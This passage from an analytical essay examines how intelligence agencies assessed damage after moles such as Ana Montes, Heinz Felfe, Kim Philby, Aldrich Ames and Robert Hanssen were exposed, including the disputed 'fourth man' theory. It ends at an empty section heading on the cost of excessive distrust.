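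The CIA then ordered its operations officers to tell analysts more about their sources' identities and possible motives. Jami Miscik, the head of the agency's analysts, told her staff that "barriers to sharing information must be removed", according to The New York Times. The change also increases the risk of betrayal, since each additional person who knows a source's identity could reveal it. Ames could name so many people partly because his job gave him access to their files.

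Since 2007, a directive from the Director of National Intelligence has required analysts to cite the reports behind their finished intelligence and describe the quality of the sources. An agency that recalls a report can now search for the papers that cite it, whereas the DAT had to rely largely on what readers remembered. The search will still miss a paper that cites an earlier assessment instead of the raw report, unless someone also checks the earlier assessment's citations.

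## Re-examining the spy's own analysis and casework

A spy who worked as an analyst may have slanted her conclusions even if every report she used was genuine. Reviewers therefore can't rely on withdrawing tainted reports and checking whether the conclusions still hold, as they can when such reports have misled honest analysts. They have to work out what a loyal colleague would have concluded from the same evidence.

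Ana Montes spied for Cuba throughout her 16 years as an analyst at the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency. The FBI arrested her on 21 September 2001, and she was sentenced to 25 years in prison the following year. At the time of her arrest, she was the agency's senior Cuba analyst, and officials across the government had relied on what she told them about Cuba.

### What Montes wrote and influenced

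The Department of Defense Office of Inspector General's *Review of the Actions Taken to Deter, Detect and Investigate the Espionage* (2005) traces Ana Montes's career in detail, although censors have blacked out much of the report. Cuban intelligence recruited her in late 1984, when she was a paralegal at the Justice Department and angry about American support for the Contra rebels in Nicaragua. She joined the Defense Intelligence Agency in September 1985.

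Her early papers covered El Salvador and Guatemala, where she privately sided with the left-wing insurgents. Her supervisor wrote that policymakers, the armed services and other agencies had praised the papers for their timeliness and clarity. Readers could easily judge those qualities, but they would have needed to know the underlying reports to judge whether a paper was fair to both sides.

She began working on Nicaragua in 1990 and on Cuba in February 1993. She briefed Nicaragua's president-elect, represented the DIA at interagency meetings, and helped draft the directives on what American intelligence officers should find out about Cuba from human sources. She won one of the highest awards the head of the CIA could give, with a citation signed by Deutch praising her for strengthening a "collegial strategy" among the analysts who worked on Cuba.

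On 24 February 1996 Cuban fighters shot down two small aircraft belonging to Brothers to the Rescue, a Cuban exile group based in Florida, and killed four people. Montes helped to shape the official response, spending about two weeks at the Pentagon as the Cuba expert for the Joint Staff's crisis task force.

A colleague found Montes's conduct suspicious. The day before the attack, she had arranged for government officials to meet representatives of the Center for Defense Information, a Washington think tank that had just sent a group of retired American officers to Cuba. About a day after the attack, one of the think tank's representatives told the press that the American government shared the blame. The colleague thought that Cuban intelligence had orchestrated these events with Montes's help to influence American opinion. A DIA investigator interviewed Montes and others who knew about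 the meeting. Their accounts matched hers, and he could not substantiate the allegation.

The colleague was right to distrust her, but he may have been wrong about the meeting. An honest Cuba analyst would also have wanted officials to hear from people who had just met Cuban officers. A disloyal analyst mostly does what a loyal one would do in the same job, so reviewers can seldom learn much from her actions alone.

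### Whether anyone re-read her work

Two official reviews followed Montes's conviction. In April 2002 the head of the CIA ordered a damage assessment, which the National Counterintelligence Executive issued in classified form in January 2005. According to the Department of Defense Office of Inspector General, the assessment's terms of reference focused on identifying the secrets she had put at risk. The inspector general's review examined how the DIA had hired, cleared and eventually caught her. His staff reviewed more than 250,000 pages and over 40 transcripts of her debriefings, and interviewed her in September 2004. Neither review's stated task included checking her papers for slanted conclusions.

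The damage assessors did, however, learn something about Montes's influence. Van Cleave, who oversaw the assessment, told Congress that Montes had compromised virtually everything the United States knew about Cuba and had also been able to influence estimates "in her conversations with colleagues" (House Committee on Foreign Affairs, *Cuba's Global Network of Terrorism, Intelligence, and Warfare*, 2012). Van Cleave's testimony is important because she had access to the secret findings, but her opening statement did not identify any particular estimate or explain how much Montes had changed it. The Washington Times (2003) went further and wrote that Montes had been able to influence American policy.

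Influence through conversation is hard to reverse. If Montes had persuaded a colleague over several years that some worry about Cuba was exaggerated, her name would not appear on his paper. He might believe he had reached his view alone, and the view might be correct. An assessor who distrusted everyone who agreed with her would soon have no Cuba experts left to consult.

An assessor also could not assume that her colleagues had reached their shared conclusions independently. Christopher Simmons, a retired DIA counterintelligence officer, told the same hearing that Cuban doctrine called for three agents in an organisation like the DIA, so that Havana could check each one's reports against the others'. He inferred that at least two more remained. The doctrine is weak evidence that they existed, because a service may not always follow its doctrine. Simmons also thought Havana would place the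 others outside her analytic field.

Montes said she tried very hard not to say or write anything she could not support with the available intelligence. She had good reason to be careful, because an analyst who kept making unsupported excuses for Cuba would have attracted attention. She also said the Cubans did not control her or assign her tasks.

She was not a reliable witness, though. She insisted that the Cubans had no part in her decision to apply to the DIA, but her own lawyer said during plea negotiations that they had directed her to the agency and helped with her application. Ten years before her arrest, a security review had noted her tendency to "twist the truth" after she admitted giving false information when she first applied. Her claim about her analysis is plausible, but reviewers would need to check it against the papers.

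### Bias by omission

Even if Montes kept to her rule of writing only what the evidence supported, she could have misled her readers by choosing which evidence to mention. To find this kind of bias, a reviewer has to go back to the reports she could have used and see what she left out, because each sentence in her paper would match its source.

Suppose that an analyst has 20 usable reports about a country's weapons, and that eight of them suggest a threat. Her paper cites five reports, none of them from those eight. If she had picked the five at random, the chance of missing all eight would have been

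C(12,5) / C(20,5) = 792 / 15,504 ≈ 5 per cent,

where C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k reports from n. One such paper is only mildly suspicious. If she does the same in three papers, each based on a different set of 20 reports, the chance falls to about one in 7,500.

This would show that she did not choose the reports at random, but analysts are not supposed to. They leave out reports from doubtful sources, and the eight alarming reports may all have come from exiles with a record of exaggeration. A loyal analyst who believed that the country was harmless might also have left them out. The reviewer therefore has to check how reliable each report seemed at the time and whether other analysts who had the same reports used them. If her colleagues cited the alarming reports and she alone did not, the case against her is much stronger.

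Montes believed that the DIA could monitor its computers, so she searched only for subjects she could explain as part of her job. Any surviving records of her searches should therefore give reviewers a fairly good picture of the material she had when she wrote her analysis. Such records would be less useful for someone like Hanssen, who read widely outside his duties.

The spy's part in setting questions for intelligence collectors is harder to review. If an analyst leaves a question off the list, collectors may never look for the answer, leaving no report for a reviewer to find years later. The reviewer could compare the list with those for similar countries and ask why a subject is missing. But there may be an innocent reason, such as a shortage of sources, and the reviewer can't know what the collectors would have found.

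Her spying could also have distorted analysis that she wrote honestly. Havana learned from her what the Americans knew about Cuba, so it could hide what they had not yet found or show their sources something misleading. A new analyst who redid her work from the same reports could be misled in the same way, because this checks her judgement but not the reports.

Reviewers with limited time could reasonably start with the subjects on which her loyalties gave her the strongest reason to mislead. At various times her job also covered the Dominican Republic, Brazil and Panama, but she told the Cubans that she would pass information only on countries that interested her, mainly Nicaragua and later Cuba. A routine paper on the Brazilian armed forces was probably honest, since she had little to gain by slanting it and good work helped her keep her job. Her papers on El Salvador deserve an early look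 despite the praise, because she wanted the other side to win.

### The 1998 assessment of the Cuban threat

The dispute over Montes's analysis has centred on an assessment the Pentagon sent to Congress in May 1998, which concluded that Cuba did not pose a significant military threat to the United States or its neighbours. The DIA had prepared it with the CIA, the National Security Agency, the State Department's intelligence bureau and the intelligence centre of the military command responsible for Latin America.

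John Bolton, then an under secretary of state, attacked the assessment in a speech in May 2002. He called it unbalanced, said that Montes had helped draft it, and cited Cuban espionage as a major reason it underplayed the threat. Montes did have a motive to underplay it. She told her debriefers that she did not regard Cuba as an enemy or a threat, and she feared that the United States would find a pretext to invade it. An official finding that Cuba was weak and defensive would have made an invasion harder to justify.

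The critics also complained that people kept using her work after her conviction. Americas Quarterly's *The Spies Nobody Knows* objects that Congresswoman Kathy Castor included text from a "discredited report" by Montes in a letter urging President Barack Obama to remove Cuba from the list of state sponsors of terrorism.

The main conclusion of the 1998 assessment, however, had a lot of support that did not depend on Montes. Cuba had lost its Soviet subsidies after 1991, and its armed forces had shrunk and could no longer maintain much of their equipment. Satellites could photograph aircraft and tanks that seldom moved. Four other organisations had contributed, and their analysts could have objected to a conclusion that the evidence did not support. William Cohen, the defence secretary, also attached a letter raising his own concerns about Cuba's spying and its potential to develop biological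 weapons.

Later assessments of whether Cuba was researching biological weapons also give some support to Montes's defenders. In 1999, while she was still at the DIA, the American agencies judged that Cuba had at least a limited research effort. When they reconsidered in 2004, nearly three years after her arrest, they were no longer sure. If she had been holding down their estimate of the threat, it should have tended to rise once she was gone. But by 2004 the failure to find such weapons in Iraq had made analysts generally more cautious, so the change is only modest evidence about Montes.

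The conclusion is also very weak evidence that she was slanting her work. Suppose an honest analyst would have had an 80 per cent chance of finding no significant threat, because the evidence pointed that way, and an analyst protecting Cuba would have been certain to report the same. An assessor who initially thought there was a 50 per cent chance that she had slanted the paper should then raise that only to about 56 per cent. Her disloyalty gives assessors good reason to check the finding, though it is poor evidence that the finding was wrong.

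The main conclusion was probably right, but the public evidence cannot rule out that Montes softened particular passages. The best place to look would be the successive drafts and the other agencies' comments. If she repeatedly cut or weakened warnings that others had proposed, the drafts might show it even though the final text was defensible.

### Felfe's successes

Heinz Felfe built his reputation on casework, much of which the KGB supplied. Felfe, a former officer in the Nazi foreign intelligence service, in 1951 joined the West German foreign intelligence organisation that became the Federal Intelligence Service (BND) in 1956. For six years he was deputy chief of the section that countered Soviet espionage. He worked for the KGB until he was arrested in November 1961, after a CIA source inside Polish intelligence provided the lead that exposed him.

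The CIA's *KGB Exploitation of Heinz Felfe* (1969) re-examines Felfe's most important cases. One of the earliest involved an agent called BALTHASAR, who reported on Soviet uranium mining in East Germany and whom the BND considered one of its better sources. BALTHASAR had been a KGB agent from the start. His BND handler, Hans Clemens, was an old friend of Felfe and also a Soviet spy. Meetings with BALTHASAR gave Clemens an official reason to visit West Berlin, and from there he could easily cross to the East to meet the KGB officer who ran them both.

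Felfe became known as an authority on Soviet espionage through the case of LENA, an East German publisher and political official who was already reporting to the BND under KGB control. In January 1954, shortly after Felfe moved to the counterintelligence group at headquarters, LENA said the KGB had recruited him to build a spy network in Bonn. This made him a counterintelligence case, and Felfe took charge of it. LENA passed on information that his KGB handlers had supposedly let slip, which exposed several genuine Soviet and East German agents. He also supplied details about the KGB's headquarters at Karlshorst in East Berlin, and his case became the BND's most important in counterintelligence.

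The case made the KGB look incompetent. LENA's network in Bonn achieved almost nothing. He suggested many possible recruits, but the only real agent the KGB gained was an ailing man in the government press office who collected papers from wastebaskets.

This was also bias by omission, but here the KGB chose what to leave out. Suppose the KGB had 20 agents in Bonn and let the BND see only the five worst. The BND could describe all five accurately and still badly misjudge the KGB. To correct the mistake, a reviewer would have to ask how the BND had learned of each case.

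A review of only Felfe's conclusions about West German officials would miss most of the harm, because the casework also gave him a pretext to collect information on them for the KGB. LENA would report that the KGB was interested in a certain official. Felfe could then check the official's name in West German and allied files, and later carry out a full investigation, on the grounds that the BND needed to know whether the man was vulnerable. He passed the results to the KGB, and LENA would report that his handler had lost interest. Felfe also obtained a ruling from the federal attorney general that material the other side demonstrably knew was no longer secret, so that LENA could pass it to the KGB to keep the case alive.

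Some of Felfe's successes were real. In the SOKOLOV case, West German authorities arrested five Soviet military intelligence agents and identified about 200 other suspects. The KGB nevertheless gave Felfe a rare bonus. The CIA study suggests that the KGB willingly sacrificed the agents to learn how the West German services and the CIA worked together. The KGB also gained evidence that led to the arrest of Sokolov, a Soviet officer who may have been genuinely willing to defect, so the Western services may have lost a valuable source. Reviewers could not simply reverse the case's findings, because the five agents were guilty even if the KGB had wanted them caught.

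Investigators can also stop looking once they have found something true. In February 1954 Petr Deryabin, a KGB officer who knew the codenames of Felfe and Clemens but not their identities, defected to the West. Four months later the KGB planted a report in a hiding place in West Germany, arranged for a supposed witness to tell the police about it, and sent another agent to collect it and be caught. The police saw through the trick. But the report accurately described the staff and work of a BND field base, so somebody must have betrayed the base.

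Felfe played an important part in the search for the traitor, which led to Ludwig Albert, a senior officer at the base. A captured East German agent named Albert in 1955, and Albert was arrested and killed himself. Evidence in his home confirmed that he had worked for an Eastern service. Albert had also correctly accused Felfe of being a Soviet agent, and the investigation silenced him. According to the CIA study, the KGB probably meant to use Albert to divert attention from Felfe, but hard evidence is lacking.

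Its judgement is firmer on an operation called ZUVERSICHT, because the CIA had a Soviet source. The West Germans had turned an agent of Soviet military intelligence, and Felfe told the KGB. At the KGB's request, Soviet military intelligence kept running the agent for four years, but with as little effort as possible and increasingly careless communications. Felfe cited this as evidence that Soviet military intelligence was incompetent. Pyotr Popov, a Soviet officer who spied for the CIA, confirmed that the Soviets knew the agent had been turned. The CIA also knew when they had found out, so it could compare how they had treated him before and after. They had become careless because they no longer needed to protect him.

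Hindsight may have made some of the other cases look cleverer than they were. Once the CIA knew that Felfe was a mole, it was natural to see a KGB plan behind anything odd in his files. The CIA could not determine what the KGB had been trying to achieve in his last major case, which his arrest interrupted. Felfe never confessed to more than investigators could prove, though two less important agents who had worked with him were more forthcoming. But several CIA officers had found the cases "peculiar" at the time, and one, who was responsible for liaison on the BND's security, had thought they pointed to a mole.

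Approval from Felfe's superiors had offered little protection. The CIA believed that his immediate superior when he took over LENA was probably another KGB agent. Elsewhere in the BND, strict limits on who could know about each case kept honest officers from comparing cases. An assessor who found several signatures on one of Felfe's decisions could not assume that each signer had independently judged it sound.

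### Philby and the Volkov affair

Philby was in an even better position than Felfe to block an inquiry, because he ran MI6's section on Soviet espionage. In the late summer of 1945 Volkov, who worked under diplomatic cover in Istanbul, offered to defect. He promised to identify Soviet agents in British service, including one in a senior counterintelligence post. He asked the British not to mention him in telegrams, because he believed the Soviets could read them.

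The offer therefore went to London by diplomatic bag, and the chief of MI6 gave it to Philby. In *My Silent War*, a memoir he published from Moscow in 1968, Philby describes how he arranged to handle the case himself and flew to Istanbul. By the time the British tried to reach Volkov, nearly three weeks after his first approach, Soviet agents had seized him.

Philby then wrote MI6's report on what had gone wrong. By his own account, he pointed out that Volkov's insistence on the diplomatic bag had caused a long delay, during which the Soviets could easily have found Volkov out. He suggested that Volkov might have behaved suspiciously, been overheard by a hidden microphone, or lost his nerve and confessed. He considered adding that somebody might have warned the Soviets, but left this out on the grounds that there was no solid evidence for it.

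Each explanation in the report was plausible, and the delay was real. A reader who checked everything Philby wrote would have found no false statement about the dates or the message's route. To see the problem, the reader would have had to notice that an explanation was missing and ask who had known about the offer, a short list that included Philby.

MI6 and MI5 eventually returned to the case. According to the memoir, when Milmo interrogated Philby in December 1951, he pointed out that Soviet radio traffic from London to Moscow had jumped two days after Volkov's information reached London, and that traffic from Moscow to Istanbul had then risen too. Philby said he could not explain it. This evidence was useful because it did not depend on anything Philby had written. It strongly suggested a leak in London, although it could not show who was responsible.

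The MI5 files released in 2025 largely settle that question, since they record Philby's admission to Elliott. His memoir, written in Moscow, where the KGB could influence what he said, is therefore not the only source for the main facts in it.

The files also show how much Philby helped shape MI5's early understanding of his own case. In June 1951 he came under suspicion of using Burgess to warn Maclean that the British were about to question him. Dunton describes how Philby tried to shift the blame to Burgess in his interviews with Dick White, MI5's head of counterintelligence. Coldspur's *Special Bulletin* (2025), a researcher's analysis of the first of the 21 files on Philby, adds that he typed two statements for White, of 11 and 7 pages, about his relationship with Burgess and his own career. In one of them he misdated his first marriage by about two months.

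According to Coldspur, White was poorly prepared, interrupted often and suggested answers to Philby. White encouraged Philby to agree that Burgess might have learned about the search for Maclean by seeing papers in Philby's office or talking to Philby's secretary. Afterwards White told Washington that Philby had answered with "frankness" when questioned about his own position and his association with Burgess. Coldspur is severely critical of White and puts forward an unconfirmed theory about Philby's early dealings with MI6. But if its account of the transcripts is fair, MI5 was still treating its main suspect partly as an expert adviser on the leak.

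Coldspur also argues that MI5 is holding back an earlier file. A biography of White describes papers from 1939, including a report that contrasted Philby's communism at Cambridge with his later support for fascism. Neither that report nor the career summary filed with it is in the released material. The biography is reasonable evidence that the papers existed, but MI5 may since have lost or destroyed them.

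The MI5 files concern Philby as a suspect and do not review his professional work. MI6 keeps its own operational records closed. As head of MI6's Soviet section, Philby could decide which hints of Soviet espionage deserved attention. A file he closed to protect someone might look much like one he closed because the lead was worthless. MI6 would have had to reopen both kinds to tell them apart, and it has never said publicly how many it reopened.

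## How long assessments took and which losses stayed unexplained

The Damage Assessment Team took almost 20 months to assess what Ames had done. He had spied for nearly nine years before the assessment began, so the CIA had no full account of the harm until more than a decade after he started spying.

| Spy | Began spying | First suspected | Exposed | Damage assessment | Later changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
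| Kim Philby | 1934 | 1951 | Confessed in January 1963 | Inquiry from June to December 1951; no full assessment is public | MI5 released files in January 2025 |
| Jonathan Pollard | June 1984 | Autumn 1985 | Arrested in November 1985 | CIA study finished in 1987 | Censored version released later |
| Aldrich Ames | April 1985 | November 1989 | Arrested on 21 February 1994 | Ordered on 10 March 1994; draft planned for 1 May 1995; completed in October 1995 | Fuller public account in December 1995; Hanssen found in 2001 to have betrayed some of the same sources |
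| Robert Hanssen | November 1979 | August 1990 by a relative; late 2000 by investigators | Arrested on 18 February 2001 | Put off until after the arrest; still under way in May 2002; end date not public | Start of spying moved from 1985 to 1979 in July 2001 |
| Ana Montes | Late 1984 | 1996 | Arrested on 21 September 2001 | Ordered in April 2002; issued in January 2005 | None public |

The Ames assessment seems to have run late. In January 1995 the DAT hoped to have a draft by 1 May, according to the CIA memo on its meeting with military intelligence. The Harvard Crimson reported that Frederick Hitz, the CIA's inspector general, told a Harvard Law School audience that March that the assessment would come out in five or six months. Deutch briefed Congress on 31 October. The draft may still have been ready on time, because the DAT had promised to let the armed services comment on it, and such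 a review can easily take months.

The damage assessment of the Hanssen case has no public end date. In August 2003, the Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General issued a separate review of why the FBI had failed to deter or catch Hanssen. The full version of that review ran to 674 pages, and the public received a 31-page summary.

The summary also shows how much the date of "first suspicion" depends on whose suspicion counts. In August 1990 Hanssen's brother-in-law, also an FBI agent, heard that Hanssen's wife had found $5,000 in unexplained cash in a drawer. He reported this to a supervisor, who dismissed it. Investigators did not look into Hanssen for another ten years.

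### Why the work took so long

Most of the delay came before the assessments began. Each year a mole stayed in place added documents he might have passed on and reports the opponent might have tainted.

Secrecy between the CIA and the FBI probably delayed the Ames case by several years. The Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the FBI's Performance in Uncovering the Espionage Activities* (1997) found reason to believe that a joint inquiry in 1987 or 1988 would have made Ames a suspect. He was one of only about forty CIA employees with access to all the sources lost in 1985 and 1986. The bank records that later incriminated him already existed, but nobody asked for them until the summer of 1992.

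By the time a joint inquiry began in mid-1991, the CIA had known for about a year and a half that Ames had paid cash for a $540,000 house. It had not told the FBI, although it had agreed in 1988 to give the bureau timely notice of such concerns.

The FBI's own search was little better. Its six-person task force estimated that as many as 250 people in the Washington field office alone had probably known about its lost sources, Motorin and Martynov, but did not try to find out whether any of them had unexplained wealth or unreported contacts with Soviets. In its final report, in September 1987, the task force said it had found no evidence of a current mole in the FBI, but did not disclose that it had barely investigated the staff. Anyone who later relied on that report to rule out the FBI would have been misled.

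Another FBI project, which set out to resolve every past allegation of a mole in the bureau, failed because there was too much old material. The team worked in chronological order and had reached only the 1960s after almost two years. The FBI abandoned the project in the summer of 1989 without examining the recent losses. The DAT limited itself to reports since 1985 and asked the military only about major effects, which caused it to miss things but allowed it to finish.

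Ames's prosecution delayed the damage assessment relatively little, because he pleaded guilty seven weeks after Woolsey ordered it. Hanssen took four and a half months to plead guilty, and the Los Angeles Times reported at the time that his debriefings were expected to last six months. By his sentencing, ten months after his plea, Webster's commission and three government agencies had all been questioning him, according to Police1.

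Poor records slowed the assessments. As late as 1997 the FBI could not tell the inspector general for certain who had received various top secret documents. The Russian intelligence services had better information. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence reports that the CIA sent a team to Moscow to talk to them after Ames's arrest, but the team came back with nothing.

In Philby's case the British had much of the evidence early and were slow to use it. Coldspur's *Kim Philby in 1951* gives a tentative chronology, since so much of it depends on the later recollections of Dick White, who ran the inquiry. MI5 had a dossier on Philby by early June, but White's report did not circulate until 30 November. In July a senior MI6 officer assured the heads of the FBI and CIA that Philby was guilty of nothing worse than indiscretion, even though MI6 had decided to make him resign. Winston Churchill,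 who had become prime minister in October, ordered an interrogation on 7 December, and Milmo questioned Philby five days later.

### Howard and the losses of 1985 and 1986

To attribute a loss to a particular spy, an assessor has to show that the spy knew about the source and told the opponent, and that the opponent acted afterwards. Even then, someone else may have told the opponent first.

The CIA's first suspect for the losses of 1985 was Edward Lee Howard. The agency had hired him in 1981 and told him about several of its Soviet sources while preparing him for a post in Moscow. It dismissed him in 1983 after he made damaging admissions during a polygraph test. The Senate committee believed that he met the KGB early in 1985 and again that May. Its report gives the first date as January 1986, evidently an error. In August 1985 a KGB defector, Vitaly Yurchenko, described a former CIA employee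 known to the KGB as "Robert", whom the CIA identified as Howard. Howard escaped FBI surveillance on 21 September and settled in the Soviet Union.

The case against Howard rests on what he knew, what Yurchenko said and the fact that he fled. According to Spyscape's *Edward Lee Howard*, he denied having contacted the Soviets while he lived in the United States. His denial is not very persuasive, but he never confessed, and he died in Moscow in 2002 without any American debriefing him. Assessors therefore had to use the files he had seen to infer which sources he had named.

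In late 1985 and early 1986, the CIA learned that the Soviets had arrested three of its most important sources. A CIA analysis found that Howard had not known about any of them, and other lost cases had begun after he left the agency. The Soviets discovered more than 20 operations in this period, and the Senate committee thought Howard could plausibly account for fewer than half.

The CIA considered several other explanations before it concentrated on finding a mole. William Casey, then its director, had a senior official review the lost cases. The official's memo concluded that each loss could have resulted from problems within that case.

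This conclusion was flawed because the memo might have given a believable reason for each loss and still have been wrong about the whole group. To use invented figures, suppose each source has a 10 per cent chance of being caught within two years because of mistakes in his own case. If the CIA has 20 such sources and their cases are independent, the chance that at least ten are caught in that time is about one in 140,000.

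Even if the losses had a common cause, it might not have been a mole. The KGB could have broken into the CIA's communications, so the agency sent test messages, but the KGB did not react to them. In 1987 suspicion fell on Marine guards at the Moscow embassy, but the CIA found no evidence that they had let the KGB in. Meanwhile, Zhomov was falsely telling the CIA that KGB surveillance had caught the sources. Some new cases also survived, which encouraged the view that the problem was over.

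The KGB's sudden arrests also misled the CIA's mole hunters, who had assumed that the KGB would protect a mole by arresting his victims gradually. Ames later said that his handlers had apologised for the speed of the arrests and blamed their political leaders.

When Ames pleaded guilty, he admitted betraying almost every Soviet source he knew of, but the dates of some losses make him an unlikely cause. The KGB caught Adolf Tolkachev, the electronics researcher, on 13 June 1985, the day Ames handed over documents naming him. For Ames to have caused the arrest, the KGB would have had to read the documents in Washington and set its trap in Moscow within hours. Time's *Victims of Aldrich Ames* reports that the CIA concluded Howard had betrayed Tolkachev first and that Ames had helped to seal his fate.

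### What Hanssen's arrest changed

After Hanssen's arrest in 2001, the agencies had to revise some of these attributions. Pluta, the FBI's case agent, counted three sources whom both Hanssen and Ames had named, and wrote that Hanssen named them to protect himself from exposure. Two of the three were Motorin and Martynov, whom Ames had named four months before Hanssen did.

It may be impossible to say which man caused their deaths. The KGB might have arrested them on Ames's word alone, or it might have wanted confirmation from a second, independent source. The earlier date matters more for a damage assessment, but the second betrayal still deserves attention because it shows that another leak exists.

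The FBI had also blamed the wrong agency for many of its own losses. In 1988 it studied more than 50 operations that had gone wrong since 1986, including human sources, double agents and technical equipment. The study suggested that a mole in the CIA was the more likely explanation. The inspector general later found that Hanssen had compromised most of the significant operations in the study. He had also given away an expensive technical programme. According to Deseret News' *Mole hunters tracked Hanssen*, the loss of that programme was the main reason for setting up a new mole-hunting unit after Ames.

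The most striking revision concerned Dmitri Polyakov, the GRU general code-named Top Hat. Hanssen had betrayed him several years before Ames did, yet Polyakov remained free until 1986. Perhaps the GRU did not believe an anonymous American, or did not want to admit to the KGB that one of its generals was a spy. Published accounts date his execution to either 1986 or 1988. If Hanssen's warning led only to suspicion, Ames's betrayal may still have caused Polyakov's death. But Moscow had called Polyakov home from India in 1980, and an assessor would now have to ask whether Hanssen's warning was the reason.

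### The Albanian landings

For decades, writers blamed Philby for the failure of the British and American landings in Albania, which began in 1949. He helped coordinate the operations from Washington and knew a great deal about the plans, so he could easily have betrayed them. Albanian security forces were sometimes waiting when the agents arrived.

The dates limit how far Philby's spying can explain the CIA's losses in Albania. He left Washington in June 1951, but the agency kept sending people in, and losing them, for about two more years. He could not have passed on the times and places of landings planned after he left, though what he had already revealed about the recruits and methods might still have helped the Albanians.

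Newer accounts give more weight to leaks among the exiles from whom agents were recruited. Many lived in crowded camps in Italy, Greece and Germany, where recruitment was hard to hide and Albanian informers could mix with them. The Albanian authorities also captured radio operators and made them send messages inviting more agents. These messages could have destroyed later missions without any help from Philby.

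The lesson of the Albanian losses, for anyone planning another landing, was that Philby, the exile groups and the captured radios had all been unsafe. If MI6 had blamed Philby for every loss, it might have assumed that the problem ended when he left.

### The claim of a fourth man

Howard, Ames and Hanssen did not seem to account for all the losses. Milt Bearden, who became deputy head of the CIA's Soviet division in the summer of 1985, wrote in *No Letup in Search for 'the 4th Man'* (Los Angeles Times) that mole hunters soon concluded there had to be another traitor.

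The earliest losses are the most puzzling. The Senate committee reports that Moscow suddenly recalled a CIA source in May 1985, several weeks before Ames handed over his list. That month the KGB also recalled Oleg Gordievsky, an officer secretly working for Britain. Smithsonian Magazine (2015) lists him among the sources whose exposure made 1985 a catastrophe for the United States and Britain.

Ames said he originally planned, in April, to sell the Soviets only the names of double agents they had sent themselves. If he kept to that plan until June, he did not cause the recalls in May. But he may have revealed more in April and May than he admitted. Howard could also have known about some of the cases, and the KGB may have noticed something suspicious without help from a mole.

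In *The Fourth Man* (2022), the former CIA officer Robert Baer argued that a senior CIA officer who was never caught explained the gaps. According to The Intercept (2022), much of the argument goes back to Alexander Zaporozhsky, a KGB officer who began talking to the CIA in Ethiopia in 1988. He said that the KGB had moles in both the CIA and the FBI, and later reported one in the CIA who ranked higher than Ames. Two former FBI counterintelligence officials, Jim Milburn and John Lewis, told The Intercept that they believed there was a fourth man. So did Diana Worthen, one of the CIA investigators who had looked for him.

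The investigators listed unexplained events in a matrix and compared them with records of which officers had known about each operation and where they had travelled. The Daily Beast's *Inside the Hunt for Russia's 'Fourth Man' Within the CIA* cites Baer as saying that in November 1994 the matrix pointed to Paul Redmond, the counterintelligence chief who had led the CIA's search for Ames. Redmond, who has not been charged with anything, told Law&Crime that Baer's book was "hogwash" and that he had never been a Russian spy.

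A matrix like this can easily pick out an innocent person. Suppose five losses are unexplained, and each of 40 senior officers knew about half of the agency's Russian cases. The chance that a particular officer knew about all five is one in 32, but the chance that at least one of the 40 did is about 72 per cent, even if none of them is a spy. Officers who had spent their careers on Russia would be especially likely to match.

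Rita (2023), in *A Response To The Fourth Man by Robert Baer*, confirms that Redmond was high on the list because of his access, but adds that dozens of others were also on it and some fitted as well or better. Rita joined the mole-hunting unit in 1995, later ran it, and wrote its classified history. He says that the mole the agencies had sought since 1993 was without doubt Hanssen. Three former heads of CIA counterintelligence, Sulick, Webb and Kelton (2023), agree in *Former CIA Counterintelligence Chiefs Weigh in on The Fourth Man*, and say that Zaporozhsky was mistaken in placing the mole at the CIA.

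Their best argument is that Redmond knew the identities of the Russian sources who were helping to find the mole, and those sources survived. Ames and Hanssen had betrayed people who might expose them, and Philby had betrayed Volkov for the same reason. Baer answers that Moscow might have let valuable operations continue to protect its agent.

The KGB did protect George Blake this way when it left the Berlin tunnel alone. But the tunnel was unlikely to expose Blake, whereas these sources were working with the people looking for a mole, so leaving them alone would have been far more dangerous. Baer's theory also requires Moscow to have sacrificed a useful spy, the CIA officer Harold Nicholson, whom the Americans arrested in 1996.

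Rita and his allies had a stake in the dispute because they were defending a colleague and their own work, and most of the records they rely on are secret. Rita's unit had also been convinced for four years that an innocent CIA officer was the mole. But Baer had no counterintelligence experience, and his main CIA sources had lost access to the investigation well before investigators identified Hanssen. On the public evidence, the case against Redmond is very weak.

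Ruling out another undiscovered spy is harder. According to Rita, a few leads almost always remain unexplained after a spy has confessed. By the mid-2000s the unit had found solid explanations for the leads left over from Hanssen's case and had concluded that they did not point to a fourth man, though this does not prove there was none. Redmond used to say it was "an actuarial certainty" that foreign services had penetrated the CIA.

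The dispute also affects the earlier assessments, because Redmond oversaw the one on Hanssen, according to Sulick and colleagues. If Redmond had been a mole, someone would have to redo that assessment. Moscow could also exploit the search for a fourth man. Baer has offered money to Russians who come forward with information, so Moscow could send a source it controls to accuse whomever it likes.

### What archives and defectors settled later

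Defectors have been most useful when they knew specific facts that investigators could check. In 1996 Zaporozhsky reported that Russian intelligence had recruited a CIA officer in Kuala Lumpur who now worked at the agency's training centre. Very few people fitted that description, and the CIA quickly identified Nicholson. Zaporozhsky was less reliable when he described a mole by his supposed employer and seniority. In 2000, material from Moscow showed that he was wrong, and forensic evidence identified the mole as Hanssen.

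Soviet evidence has also changed the history of Philby's case. After Burgess and Maclean disappeared on 25 May 1951, MI5 interviewed Philby mainly to find out how Maclean had received a last-minute warning. But according to Coldspur, KGB archives and the memoirs of Yuri Modin, the spies' KGB handler in London, show that Moscow had decided by 17 May to get Maclean out. British files show that on 24 May officials postponed Maclean's questioning until 18 June.

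Philby had known about the search for Maclean since January and had plenty of time to pass on what he knew. Burgess, who was close to Philby in Washington, returned from there on 7 May and met Maclean two days later. MI5 was right to suspect Philby, but the last-minute warning it was investigating was unnecessary and probably never happened.

Russia also has an unexplained loss, the exposure of Ames. When Bearden met Zhomov in Moscow after Hanssen's arrest, Zhomov was hunting for whoever had betrayed Ames. The CIA says it identified Ames through analysis, but Zhomov was certain that a Russian had given him away. The Intercept credits Zaporozhsky with some of the information that led to Ames.

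The most recent large case may lead the United States to reopen a damage assessment. In December 2023 the Justice Department charged Victor Manuel Rocha, a former ambassador to Bolivia, with secretly working for Cuba since 1981. In the 1990s he had served on the National Security Council staff at the White House and at the American mission in Havana. He pleaded guilty in April 2024, received a 15-year sentence, and agreed to help with any damage assessment, but no findings appear to be public.

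Rocha's assessors would have to examine more than forty years, including work he did when most records were on paper. As a diplomat, he could also have influenced policy. He and Montes were both spying throughout her career at the DIA. The government finished its assessment of Montes 18 years before it arrested Rocha, so it may have blamed her for Cuban losses that he caused, or dated those losses too late, as the DAT apparently did with Polyakov.

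## The cost of distrusting too much

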